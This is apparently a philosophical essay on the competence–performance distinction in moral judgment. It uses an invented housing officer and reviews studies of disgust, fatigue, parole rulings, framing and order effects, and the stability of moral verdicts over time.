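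Chomsky warns that a proposed test of what speakers know must agree with their intuitions in many clear cases before anyone can trust it in unclear ones. The same applies to a set of principles meant to describe the officer's moral judgment. If it ranked a family with a roof above a family sleeping in a car, it would misdescribe her judgment, however neatly it settled the close calls.

But her competence and her standards are not quite the same. A set of principles that matched her rested scores would have to include the two-point penalty she steadily applies to families on one estate. In Mikhail's terms, that penalty is one of her operative principles and therefore part of her competence. It isn't one of her standards, because she doesn't accept it. We can find the penalty by matching principles to her settled scores, but only she can say whether she accepts it.

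Someone who learns which principle lies behind her moral verdicts can start to apply it on purpose, and presumably she can also decide to drop it. Grammar has no real equivalent of this. As Hauser and colleagues point out, linguists who discover an abstract rule of their language don't speak any differently afterwards. Whether people endorse their moral principles once they see them is a separate empirical question.

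We can do this work without first settling what moral judgments are. The *Outline* says it makes no difference to finding the principles whether the judgments come from an intuition of special moral properties or from emotional attitudes with ordinary social causes. Kürthy (2019), in *"Ought Implies Can" as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*, also holds that we can study how people reach moral verdicts without taking sides in metaethics. So a realist and an error theorist can run the same test on the officer and agree on its result.

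### Objections to the analogy

Thomas Nagel made the best-known objection to the analogy in 1973. If native speakers agree that something is English, it is English, but people can agree to condemn something that isn't wrong. Most of Huckleberry Finn's neighbours, for example, would have condemned him for helping Jim escape slavery.

Mikhail replies that Nagel has overlooked the difference between competence and performance. Agreement among speakers does not settle what is grammatical, since nearly all of them would reject the sentence about the boy and the students, which Chomsky counts as grammatical. Linguists decide such cases by using a theory, and moral theorists can do the same. This answers Nagel's point about English, but it doesn't help much with the case of Huck's neighbours. A perfect description of their competence would include their support for slavery, which was not caused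 by a lapse of attention.

Nagel's objection is strong against anyone who wants to infer moral truth from moral competence. It doesn't weaken the claim about self-endorsed corrections, which doesn't depend on moral truth.

R. M. Hare objected that Rawls's method was too empirical, because it might tell us what people think, when moral philosophy should tell us what to think. Hare and Peter Singer both accused Rawls of subjectivism, and Singer also accused him of relativism. O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* (1976), answers that Rawls relies on judgments that competent judges share, not on intuitions as such, and that objectivity in ethics, as in science, requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles. He thinks that an appeal to consensus is unavoidable at some point, and grants that different societies might end up with conflicting judgments that are equally valid.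 This defence doesn't help an officer whose view of waiting time is unusual, because it relies on shared judgments. But she doesn't need it, because the question in her case is what she thinks, which Hare considered too modest a question for moral philosophy.

Norman Daniels, who did much to develop the idea of reflective equilibrium, argued in 1980 that ethics and linguistics differ over justification. Linguists describe the grammar that speakers have without asking whether they ought to have another, while moral philosophers do ask whether people ought to hold different moral views, and offer arguments that may change what they accept. Daniels therefore thought that the search for a wide equilibrium, in which everything is open to revision, is unlike the description of a grammar. I think he is right, and that the analogy works for describing a judge's present standards and the verdicts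 that depart from them, but not for the judge's deliberation about whether to change those standards.

Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob (2007) asked whether moral competence is a separate module of the mind, whether it has the layered structure of a grammar, and whether cultures differ by setting a few parameters differently, as some linguists believe languages do. They concluded that grammatical concepts have limited value for understanding moral judgment. Ron Mallon, in *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out*, considers the research worthwhile but sees no evidence for a specialised moral faculty.

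They may well be right, but slips don't require a module. A chess player who leaves his queen to be taken has made a mistake by his own standards, and nobody thinks we are born with the rules of chess. The officer may have picked up her standards from her mother, a training course and ten years of dealing with damp flats. It only matters that her standards are stable and that her verdicts can fall short of them.

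Jesse Prinz raises a harder problem, because his disagreement with the moral grammarians affects what counts as a slip. Hauser and colleagues consider a strong version of their view, on which emotion belongs to performance. If we could turn off the emotional circuits in someone's brain, her moral behaviour would suffer but her moral judgments would stay normal. Prinz thinks moral judgments are made of emotions, so without those circuits she could not make them at all. If anger leads a magistrate to give a harsher sentence, then on the strong version it has interfered with his moral competence from outside, while on Prinz's view it may be an exercise of that competence.

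Prinz can still account for slips in moral judgment. He identifies a person's values with sentiments, which are standing dispositions to feel certain emotions about certain things. If the magistrate is angry because the defendant robbed a pensioner, his anger expresses a sentiment. If he is angry because he couldn't find parking, it doesn't, and he would be embarrassed to learn that it had added a month to the sentence. The two theories describe the mind differently, but on either one the magistrate can recognise the extra month as a mistake and correct it.

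### "Performance error" as an excuse

The objection that worries me most is that the distinction protects a theory from any counterexample. If a judgment fits the proposed principles, it counts as evidence for them, and if it doesn't, the theorist can call it a performance error.

Respondents split evenly over the loop track, and a defender of the two legal rules might be tempted to say that the half who approved of the switch were confused. Martin's *Against the Linguistic Analogy* (2012) cites dissenting groups like this one against Mikhail, along with differences between men's and women's verdicts and people's partiality to the young, to relatives and to members of their own group. Martin argues that either Mikhail has the wrong rules or a grammar is the wrong model of moral thinking. Defenders could escape this dilemma by appealing to "performance error" only if they could show that these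 people were making errors. It is implausible that half the population is confused, or that people prefer their own children through a lapse of attention.

Defenders of the analogy have sometimes claimed more than they needed to. In *The Linguistic Analogy*, Dwyer, Huebner and Hauser (2010) say the theory predicts that ordinary moral judgments are "largely immune to the effects of context". If that were true, there would be few slips to correct.

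Rawls had already supplied the remedy by refusing to define competent judges by the principles they hold. We should be able to identify the bad condition without looking at the verdict. An observer can know that the officer scored a file at half past five, after thirty-six others, before he knows what score she gave. If he calls her tired only when he dislikes the score, he is using tiredness as an excuse to reject it. If he throws out those scores, he should also throw out the ones he likes from the same half-hour.

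Kürthy shows a better way to respond to awkward evidence. He thinks our moral faculty follows the principle that nobody is obliged to do what they can't do, but other researchers had reported that ordinary people don't reason this way. He identified problems in the design of their studies instead of putting the answers down to performance, and he and two colleagues ran new studies, whose results supported the principle. Critics can check this response by repeating the new studies, which they couldn't do if he had only said that the respondents must have been confused.

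### Telling a slip from a limit and from a refusal

Psychologists and philosophers had a similar dispute about reasoning. Experiments from the 1970s onwards seemed to show that people are bad at logic and probability. L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment could show human reasoning competence to be faulty. Our standards of good reasoning, he said, come from the considered intuitions of ordinary people, so ordinary people's competence must meet those standards. He concluded that apparent failures must be performance errors, gaps in education, or cases in which the experimenter had applied the wrong standard.

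Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2000) tested such excuses. If wrong answers are momentary lapses, someone who makes a mistake on one problem should be no more likely than others to make one on the next. In their studies of American students, people who avoided one classic error tended to avoid others too, so lapses could not be the whole explanation. The same people tended to have higher scores on college entrance tests, which suggested that some errors come from limits on mental capacity. But the correlations were only moderate, so capacity didn't explain everything either. Some people may have understood the question differently or rejected the standard used to judge their answers.

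We can adapt this to a single judge. Suppose that on Monday the officer's scores depart from her stated principle in four files out of forty, and on Tuesday she scores the same files again in a new order, without remembering them. If she has lapses at random in one file out of ten, the chance that she misjudges a given file on both days is one in a hundred. Over forty files, we should then expect an overlap of 0.4 files, which means usually none. If the same four files come out wrong both times, random lapses are a very poor explanation. (The calculation assumes that all files are equally easy to misread. A badly photocopied one might catch her twice.)

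Suppose she does get the same four wrong. We can then give her an hour for each file and a sheet of paper to write down who lives where and what is wrong with them. If her scores now fit her principle, her earlier errors came from limited capacity, like those of a listener who can't follow Chomsky's sentence by ear. She will probably welcome the correction, but she will need the paper again next week, whereas someone who was merely tired only needed rest.

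If more time makes no difference, we can show her the pattern. She may be dismayed to see that all four families come from the same estate, and then we have found an inconsistency. Or she may agree that the scores depart from "only need should count" but stand by them because all four families have waited for a year. In that case the principle she stated was not quite the one she holds, and correcting the scores to fit it would impose a standard she rejects.

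People do sometimes refuse in this way. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people choices that test an axiom of decision theory, then showed them arguments for and against it. The axiom is roughly that a result you would get whichever option you took should not affect your choice. Most of those who had violated the axiom still violated it afterwards. It would be odd to call this a slip, because they had seen the argument for the axiom and were not persuaded.

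Stanovich and West also counted it in favour of the textbook answer when more able students gave it, on the grounds that people who understand a problem better are more likely to accept the right standard for it. This is reasonable enough for probability, but I don't think we should do the same for moral judgment. Rawls required only normal intelligence of a competent judge, because he assumed that ordinary people have as much moral insight as brilliant ones. If the cleverest officers in the council all gave weight to waiting time, that might be a reason for our officer to listen to them, but it would not show that her own standards agreed with theirs.

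## Mood, disgust and fatigue in human moral judgment

The 11 the housing officer gave when tired is an invented example, and real people's verdicts may shift much less than hers did. Psychologists have tried to measure such shifts by deliberately putting people into a bad state and then asking them to judge something unrelated. They call such a feeling "incidental". If it changes the verdict, the change is almost certainly a slip, because very few people would say that a smell in the room bears on how wrong it was for a stranger to steal.

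### Hypnosis, a foul smell and a dirty desk

Much of this work has used disgust because, as Landy and Goodwin (2015) explain in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, it can be induced without a moral thought. A rotting carcass, for example, disgusts people without making them think that somebody has done wrong. Anger usually comes with that thought, so an experimenter who makes people angry may also have given them a moral thought.

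In the earliest published experiment, from 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised volunteers to feel a brief pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The volunteers then read short accounts of wrongdoing, half of which contained the word. They rated the same behaviour as more immoral when the word was in the text. Since the behaviour was identical, it can't explain the difference in ratings.

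In 2008, Simone Schnall and her colleagues tested whether disgust makes moral judgments harsher. In one study, some participants rated a list of wrongs in a room that smelled of fart spray. In others, participants sat at a filthy desk, wrote about a disgusting experience of their own, or watched the scene in *Trainspotting* where an addict searches a foul public toilet for his drugs. The smell made ratings harsher, but the other three methods did so only among people who tend to notice their own bodily sensations.

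The same team ran a pilot study in which plunging an arm into something gooey had no effect on people's moral verdicts. The researchers suggested that these participants knew why they felt disgusted and discounted the feeling. If so, people make this kind of self-endorsed correction unaided once the cause is obvious. Landy and Goodwin question this explanation because one of the largest effects in the literature came from people who had just swallowed a very bitter drink and presumably knew where the taste came from.

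Several later experiments found the effect in only some participants, such as those who had poor control of their attention or were bad at telling their own emotions apart. Some people may well be more prone to slips than others, but researchers who test one subgroup after another will sometimes find an effect by chance.

Other experiments found no effect. Schnall's team had reported that people who washed their hands after the *Trainspotting* scene judged less harshly than people who did not. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan repeated that study in 2014 with enough participants to have a 99% chance of detecting the effect, and found no difference. David and Olatunji used a design similar to the hypnosis experiment, training people to feel disgust at the word "part". Their participants gave the same ratings whether or not the word appeared.

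A few experiments tested feelings other than disgust. In one study, an irritating noise made people angrier and harsher about harm and unfairness, but not about offences against bodily or sexual "purity". The sound of someone vomiting made people harsher about purity offences, but not about harm and unfairness. Another team found that several arousing emotions had much the same effect as disgust, so some of the disgust results may be due to general agitation.

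### Two meta-analyses of disgust

Landy and Goodwin did a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies and usually gives more weight to the larger ones. They looked for every experiment that had induced incidental disgust before or during a moral judgment, and asked researchers for unpublished results. They found 51 studies with 5,102 participants, and 50 of the studies tested whether disgust makes people condemn wrongdoing more harshly.

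The estimated effect of disgust on the harshness of moral judgments was *d* = 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.19. *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a disgusted participant picked at random would give a harsher verdict than an undisgusted one about 53 times in 100. An experimenter would need roughly 1,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, but the studies averaged about 100 participants each.

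The published studies had an average *d* of 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03. The gap could be due to chance, but it could also reflect a tendency among researchers and journals not to publish disappointing results. Landy and Goodwin therefore applied trim and fill to the published studies. Small studies give scattered results, and without publication bias, they should fall below the average about as often as above it. Too many of the small disgust studies fell above it. Trim and fill adds imaginary studies on the other side until the scatter is even, then recalculates the average. Here it added ten, and the new estimate was −0.01, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.10.

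This correction relies on a guess about why the scatter was uneven. If the small experiments used stronger smells or nastier films, some of their larger effects would be real. But Landy and Goodwin think their uncorrected 0.11 is probably too high, because many of the experiments gave participants something to disapprove of. Viewers of *Trainspotting* may think badly of the addict as well as feel sick, and a participant at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter.

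The meta-analysis found a small to medium effect when disgust was induced by smells and tastes, which act most directly on the body. Films and pictures had less effect, and imagined disgust had almost none. Disgust also made people slightly more likely to condemn acts that were not wrong (*d* = 0.21), but only 13 studies tested this, and the effect was again larger in the published ones.

Ten years later, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025) reported an effect of 0.40 across 101 studies with 18,180 participants, measured as Hedges' *g*, which is *d* with a small adjustment for sample size. On the same assumption as before, an effect this large would make the disgusted person harsher about 61 times in 100.

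Much of the gap comes from the kinds of study included. In 40 of the 101, the researchers measured how easily each person feels disgust in general, without inducing disgust. These studies averaged 0.54, while the 61 studies of passing disgust averaged 0.30. Weighted by number of studies, the two figures average 0.40 again. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a similar link between people's general sensitivity to disgust and their moral judgments, with a correlation of 0.23 (equivalent to a *d* of about 0.47) in data from 72,443 participants.

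A lasting sensitivity to disgust doesn't cause slips. If it conflicts with a man's principles, it is more like a steady bias, such as the two points the housing officer consistently took off families from one estate. But it may not be what makes him strict. Landy and Goodwin suggest that strict people may notice other people's dirty habits more, and so feel disgust more often. In some studies, political conservatism is also associated with both disgust sensitivity and harsher judgment.

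Even without the studies of lasting sensitivity, the estimate of 0.30 is well above the 0.17 that Landy and Goodwin found in published experiments. Salvo and colleagues accepted a wider range of outcomes, including political orientation, religiosity, attitudes to other groups, guilt and volunteering. Feeling more religious after handling something dirty is not the same as judging someone more harshly.

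They also left out unpublished studies, which made up 20 of Landy and Goodwin's 51. They tested for publication bias, found little sign of it, and gave no corrected estimate. But these tests detect bias by checking whether small studies have unusually large effects, and combining studies of lasting sensitivity with studies of passing disgust could have hidden that pattern. The sensitivity studies had about 280 participants each, compared with about 115 for the others, and tended to find larger effects for reasons unrelated to publication.

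One of their own comparisons supports the lower estimate. In eight studies with 1,315 participants, people felt disgust that was not directed at anybody, which is close to what an incidental feeling is supposed to be, and then judged someone else's conduct. The average effect was −0.03, compared with 0.68 when people felt disgust towards other people and then judged other people. This fits Landy and Goodwin's suspicion about the drug addict, although the contrast weakened when Salvo and colleagues removed extreme results.

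The 0.40 is therefore good evidence that disgust and moral severity tend to go together, but the 0.11 is better evidence about how a passing feeling affects a verdict. Psychologists still disagree about whether disgust affects moral judgment at all, and the primer *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* presents the question as open.

### Tired, distracted and hurried

Researchers have studied fatigue and distraction mainly to test a theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene. He thinks people tend to rely on rules and rights when they judge quickly and effortlessly, and to weigh harms and benefits when they think hard. If he is right, a tired or distracted person should be less willing to kill one person to save five.

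Experimenters have tested this on the trolley problem and similar dilemmas in four ways. Some asked participants to remember a string of characters or a pattern of dots while they answered. Some wore participants out beforehand with a demanding task, stress or lack of sleep. Some told them to think carefully or to trust their instincts. Others limited their time to answer or made them wait before answering.

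A 2024 meta-analysis pooled 68 of these studies, with 14,003 participants. The average effect was in the direction Greene's theory predicts, but it was only 0.06, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12. Correcting for publication bias reversed the direction of the estimate, to −0.02 with trim and fill and −0.11 with a second method that is known to overcorrect.

About half of the results came from studies that did not report checking whether their method had worked. In those that passed such a check, the effect was 0.11, which is still small and not clearly different from the rest. Direct evidence on tiredness was limited, since two of the sleep-loss experiments had 26 and 37 participants. An officer who has read thirty-six files about damp flats may also be in a different condition from a student who has spent a minute memorising dots.

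These experiments can't show whether participants moved away from their own standards, because the researchers didn't establish what those standards were. Suppose fatigue leads a committed utilitarian to refuse to push a man off a footbridge, and leads someone who thinks such killing is always wrong to agree to push him. Both have departed from their own standards, but in opposite directions, so the changes would cancel out in the average.

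### Parole before lunch

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), the most famous study of tired judges, analysed 1,112 rulings by eight experienced Israeli judges who sat on two parole boards. The boards handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped for a late-morning snack and for lunch.

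The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session. The rate fell steadily to nearly zero by the end, and returned to about 65% after the food break. The pattern remained when Danziger and colleagues controlled for the severity of the crime, time served, previous sentences, and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to go to. Each of the eight judges was more favourable at the beginning of a session than at the end.

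Danziger and colleagues thought that making repeated decisions had tired the judges, who then fell back on the easy answer of denying the prisoner's request. Granting a request did seem to take more work. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and their written verdicts were nearly twice as long. The study could not separate the effects of food, rest and a better mood, since a meal break provides all three.

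If this is right, the judges made slips on a large scale without knowing it. The researchers surveyed judges, criminologists and social workers who sat on parole boards and found them unaware of the pattern. Few judges, if any, would think that prisoners deserve parole less at noon. The harm to prisoners was smaller than the word "refusal" suggests, because nearly half of the unfavourable rulings only postponed the decision, by about a month on average.

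But the order of the cases may not have been as random as Danziger and colleagues believed. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard spoke informally to people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and reported that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session and were less likely to get parole. They also heard that a board might try to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. The two researchers concluded that the peak after meals was probably a result of how the boards arranged their cases. Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained when they accounted for whether prisoners had lawyers. Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that their reply did not include whether the trend was as steep.

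Glöckner found a second problem, which would arise even if the cases came in random order. A judge who is never tired or hungry might have six minutes left before lunch. She will hear the next case if it looks simple and likely to finish in time, but put it off until after lunch if it looks complicated. Complicated cases end in parole more often, since favourable rulings take longer. The last case before lunch will therefore usually be a refusal, and the first case after lunch will more often be a grant, even though lunch has not affected her judgment.

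He simulated such a judge using the average times from the parole study, and the simulated rate of favourable rulings fell from well over 36%, the overall rate, to nearly zero. The curve was shaped much like the real one. Danziger and colleagues had also left the last 5% of cases in each session off their graph, which made the simulated fall steeper.

Glöckner's simulation shows only what could have happened, and it assumes that the judge has some idea how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say that the judges learned the details only when the prisoner appeared. Glöckner admits that foresight is a fairly strong assumption, but suggests that a judge might estimate the length of a case from the thickness of the file or the identity of the lawyer. When he removed this assumption, the fall in favorable rulings disappeared. It returned when he also dropped the last 5% of cases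 and let each ruling depend slightly on the one before.

He had another reason to doubt that the whole effect was fatigue. A fall from 65% to 5% is equivalent to a *d* of 1.96, far larger than the effects of mental tiredness in the laboratory. When 23 laboratories tested whether one demanding task makes people worse at the next, the effect was 0.04. A newer experiment, *Revisiting ego depletion*, used a harder first task that lasted 30 to 40 minutes. Across 14 samples with 2,078 participants, the effect on a test of self-control was between 0.31 and 0.35. A morning of parole hearings is more like the harder task, but even 0.35 is less than a fifth of 1.96.

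The formula that turns 65% and 5% into a *d* of 1.96 also works in reverse. If fatigue lowered the judges' willingness to grant parole by a *d* of 0.35, the rate would fall from 65% to about 50%. With a *d* of 0.04, it would fall to about 63%. A fall to 50% would still be a serious injustice to the fifteen prisoners in every hundred it kept in prison. But the experiments measured self-control, not legal decisions, so 50% is only an indication of how much of the fall to 5% fatigue might plausibly explain.

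### How much the housing officer would gain

Suppose different officers' scores for the same file have a standard deviation of 3 points, and mild disgust, perhaps from a blocked drain in the office, makes one officer harsher by Landy and Goodwin's estimate of 0.11 standard deviations. Her scores then fall by a third of a point on average. Since she scores in whole numbers, she takes one point off every third file. At the top of their confidence interval, 0.19, she would take one point off slightly more than half of the files.

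Suppose an official scores families for places in a queue, and the smell of a drain sometimes leads her to take a point off. If the drain smelled all day, every family would be about equally likely to lose the point. Most places in the queue would stay the same, and the new order would be unfair mainly to families whose scores were already close. The smell would do more harm if a plumber fixed the drain at noon, because all the families she had read about in the morning would be at a slight disadvantage to the others. A steady shift affects decisions with a fixed threshold more than it affects rankings, because a parole board that becomes stricter keeps more people in prison even if it treats them all alike.

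On this evidence, clearing the drain would improve her average score very little. If tiredness cost every file the four points the couple lost at half past five, the effect would be a *d* of 1.33, and none of the experiments supports an effect that large. The parole study does, but part of its effect, perhaps most, may come from how the boards arranged their cases.

This is the average effect, and the experiments provide much less evidence about how erratic people become. Suppose six tired officers score the same file. Three give it 2 points more than they would have when rested, and three give it 2 points less. An experimenter who compared them with six rested officers would find no difference between the averages, although every tired officer had made an error and the family's chance of a flat would depend on which officer scored its file. Most of these experiments could not detect errors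 that cancel out in this way, because each person judged a case only once, in one state. Detecting them requires giving the same person the same case again.

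## Order, wording and asking the same person twice

The housing officer doesn't believe that a family needs a flat less because she read its file straight after a sadder one. If its score falls for that reason, she has made a slip, even if she is rested and cheerful. Experimenters can look for slips like this without doing anything to the judge, by changing the order of the cases or the wording, or by asking the same question again a week later.

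### Saving five and killing one

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people the trolley case in two wordings. One described turning the trolley as saving the five workmen, the other as killing the man on the side track. Readers of both versions knew that turning the trolley would leave five people alive and one dead, but more agreed to turn it when the wording was about saving.

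The two researchers also changed the order of the dilemmas. The order affected people's answers when all the dilemmas in a set were of one kind, but it made no major difference in two other sets with different dilemmas.

*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) proposes that order affects only verdicts on acts that people normally accept, and only when they have just rejected the proposed act in another case. Someone who has refused to push a man off a footbridge is then less willing to throw the switch, but someone who has thrown the switch is no more willing to push. In the paper's experiment, 32% of people said the trolley should not be turned when they started with the milder cases, and 68% when they started with the harsher ones. But Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, points out that only 25 people read the cases in each order.

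### Philosophers and other people

Order also affected the judgments of professional philosophers, though many of them have known these cases for years. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared philosophers with other academics and with non-academics. One pair of cases involved a drowning person. In one case, someone snatches away the person's life vest, and in the other, someone fails to offer their own. Among philosophers, 38% rated the two equally if they read about the snatching first, and 25% if they read about it second. That gap of 13 points compares with 19 for other academics, 11 for non-academics and 21 for philosophers with a doctorate in ethics.

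Order also affected the principles that philosophers said they held. After reading the trolley-type cases, 62% of them endorsed the principle of double effect when one kind of case came first, and 46% when the other did. This is more troubling than a shift in a verdict because we have been measuring slips against the judge's own standards, which is hard to do if the standards she states also depend on what she has just read.

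Three years later, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not find this shift in principles again. The figures were 59% and 62%. But only 66 philosophers had taken part in conditions close to the original ones, so this doesn't rule out the earlier result.

The new study did find that verdicts on cases still changed. Its participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. All read about a runaway boxcar that they could divert onto a side track, where it would kill one person (Switch). They also read a case in which they could stop the boxcar either by pushing a hiker into its path (Push) or by using a lever to drop someone through a trapdoor (Drop). They rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

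| Case | Average rating when read first | Average rating when read second | Size of the effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

On this scale 4 means neither good nor bad, so the average rating of Switch moved from mildly good to just on the bad side of neutral. Ratings of Push and Drop also shifted, but less, which is evidence against the rule that order affects only acts people normally accept. An experiment with 25 people in each order would have been very unlikely to detect a shift as small as the one in Push.

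The order of the cases changed philosophers' ratings about as much as other people's. Ethics specialists seemed, if anything, to be more affected than other philosophers. Among the specialists, 26% rated the two cases equally when they read Switch first and 56% did when they read it second, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers. This difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that specialising in ethics helped. The 40% of philosophers who had claimed a stable opinion on the subject before the experiment did no better.

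Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This group typically spent 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the other participants. They do seem to have thought differently, because 39% of them rated the two cases equally, compared with 54% of the others. But the order of the cases affected them just as much.

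A minute and a half is not much reflection by the standards of moral philosophy. Schwitzgebel and Cushman are still inclined to think that someone with enough expertise would resist order effects. They would not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote one of the classic papers on the trolley problem, to change her mind about Push and Switch depending on which she read first.

### Whether the wording ought to count

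The same participants also chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain. The other had a one in four chance of saving everybody and a three in four chance of saving nobody. On the first such problem they read, 32% of philosophers took the gamble when the options gave the number of people who would "be saved", and 79% when the same options gave the number who would "die". The figures for other participants were 43% and 83%.

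These are slips only if the wording is irrelevant by the participants' own standards. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reasonably assume that philosophers would agree on reflection that it is, but they did not ask them in the experiment. In the best-known form of this problem, 600 people are at risk and the safe programme saves 200. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, the two wordings describe different facts and people may be right to answer them differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem people read. Instead, answers to the second problem moved towards an even split.

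A harder example in Demaree-Cotton's review is a study by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich. Participants read about someone who could save a group of people by shooting one of them. When the story was about a man called Jim, 53% of non-philosophers said he was obliged to shoot, but when it was about "you", only 19% did. Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 9% for Jim and 36% for "you". Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is a framing effect. I know things about my own motives and nerves that I don't know about Jim's, and these might affect what each of us ought to do. Someone who agrees with her could compare their answers to the two versions and keep both.

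We therefore need to ask people what they think is relevant, as well as what their verdict is. We have some reason to hope that their answers about relevance will be steadier. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* reports that an earlier study found that framing did not affect people's intuitions about which features of a case matter morally.

Order effects also raise a problem that the officer didn't have with her tired score. She knew that half past five was a bad time to judge, so she dropped the 11 and kept the 15. But neither order of the trolley cases is the bad one. Reading Push first may help someone notice that the man on the side track dies too, like the man on the footbridge. Or it may just make them reluctant to approve of any killing for the next few minutes. They can agree that the order should not have mattered and still not know which of the two verdicts to give up.

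### How many people change their verdict

A difference between two groups' answers doesn't directly measure how many people would have answered differently in the other group. Demaree-Cotton tried to estimate that number. In one study she reviewed, Nick lies to Kathy about a defect in the car he is selling her, and people judged whether the lie was worse if she was a friend than if she was a stranger. Of those who read about the stranger first, 88% said it was worse to lie to a friend, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. She concluded that 22% of people would have changed their verdict with the order and 78% would not. Across the effects she reviewed, the averages were about 20% and 80%.

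This calculation assumes that nobody moves against the general trend. Suppose *a* is the share of people who would give a certain verdict only in the first order, and *b* the share who would give it only in the second. The experiment measures *a* − *b*, but the share whose verdict depends on the order is *a* + *b*. In Nick's case, *b* could be zero, and then 22% would change their verdict, or *a* could be 34% and *b* 12%, and then 46% would. The results are consistent with any figure between these two, so Demaree-Cotton's 22% is the minimum.

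But she calculated her average only from statistically significant effects, which makes people look more changeable than they are.

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, also object to using a difference between groups to estimate how many people would change their judgments. They pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same options as either gains or losses. The average effect between groups was a *d* of 0.50, but small experiments with weak results seemed to be missing from the published record. Correcting for this with trim and fill lowered the estimate to 0.22 (confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28). That is twice Landy and Goodwin's uncorrected estimate for disgust, and unlike theirs, it did not disappear after correction.

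We can turn these figures into percentages with the formula that gave a *d* of 1.96 for the parole judges. If opinion is about evenly divided, a *d* of 0.50 means that roughly 61% of people favour an option in one wording and 39% in the other. A *d* of 0.22 means roughly 55% and 45%. So, on the corrected estimate, at least ten people in a hundred would change their verdict with the wording. All hundred could, if 55 switched one way and 45 the other. That is very unlikely, but we can't rule it out by comparing two separate groups.

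To find out, researchers have to show both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's *Moral framing effects within subjects* argues for this method and applies it to four types of framing effect. Only 19 of the 109 articles in McDonald and colleagues' review used it. The average effect in those was 0.67, but this isn't comparable with the 0.50, because the researchers divided by how much people's changes varied rather than how much their answers did.

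A person may keep the same verdict but hold it more or less strongly. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that philosophers should worry about this too, and it may be the main worry for a housing officer. She would probably say that the couple with the newborn need a flat no matter which file she read before theirs. But if she gives them 13 points instead of 15, the flat may go to another family.

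Demaree-Cotton also asks how framing effects are spread across people, which we can't tell from these experiments. If 20% of verdicts depend on the frame, each of us may be swayed one time in five, or one person in five may be swayed every time. In the first case a council would need to check every officer's work, while in the second it could find the few who are easily swayed and check theirs.

### The same question a week later

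These studies all compare two versions of a question, whereas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked the same question twice. They gave 288 people six dilemmas in which one person would die so that five could live, then repeated the dilemmas six to eight days later. Each person got the cases in the same order both times, so order couldn't explain a change. The researchers changed only the characters' names, to make people less likely to remember their earlier answers.

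People answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"). About half of the ratings (49%) changed the second time, by nearly two points on average. Many of these changes would not matter much, since someone who moves from 6 to 7 still objects. But 14% of the ratings crossed the middle of the scale, so the person now favoured what they had opposed, or the reverse. Few of these can have been careless clicks, as the average jump was about three and a half points. Crossings were least common, at 8%, for killing a patient to transplant his organs, and reached 20% for another dilemma.

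Suppose each person has a usual verdict on each dilemma and departs from it at random with probability *q*. Their two answers conflict if exactly one is a departure, which happens with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). For 14% of cases to conflict, *q* must be about 7.6%, or one verdict in thirteen. This is a rough estimate of how often people might slip when nobody has tired them, disgusted them or reworded the question, because it treats all people and dilemmas alike and ignores those who answered "Neither".

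Only 5% of participants gave the same rating to all six dilemmas both times, and 54% reversed at least one verdict. This suggests that a council should check everyone's work, though the figures cover changes over time, not changes due to framing.

These rates give us a baseline for the framing studies. If we show people one wording this week and the other next week, some will change sides even if the wording has no effect on them. To say that the wording caused the changes, we need to know how many people would have changed anyway.

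### A slip or a change of mind

Some of these people might have thought about the dilemmas during the week and changed their minds for good reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reasoned that such changes should usually last, so they invited everyone back for a third round and analysed the answers of the 241 people who completed it and passed an attention check. Instead, people who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflectiveness also did little or nothing to predict who would change.

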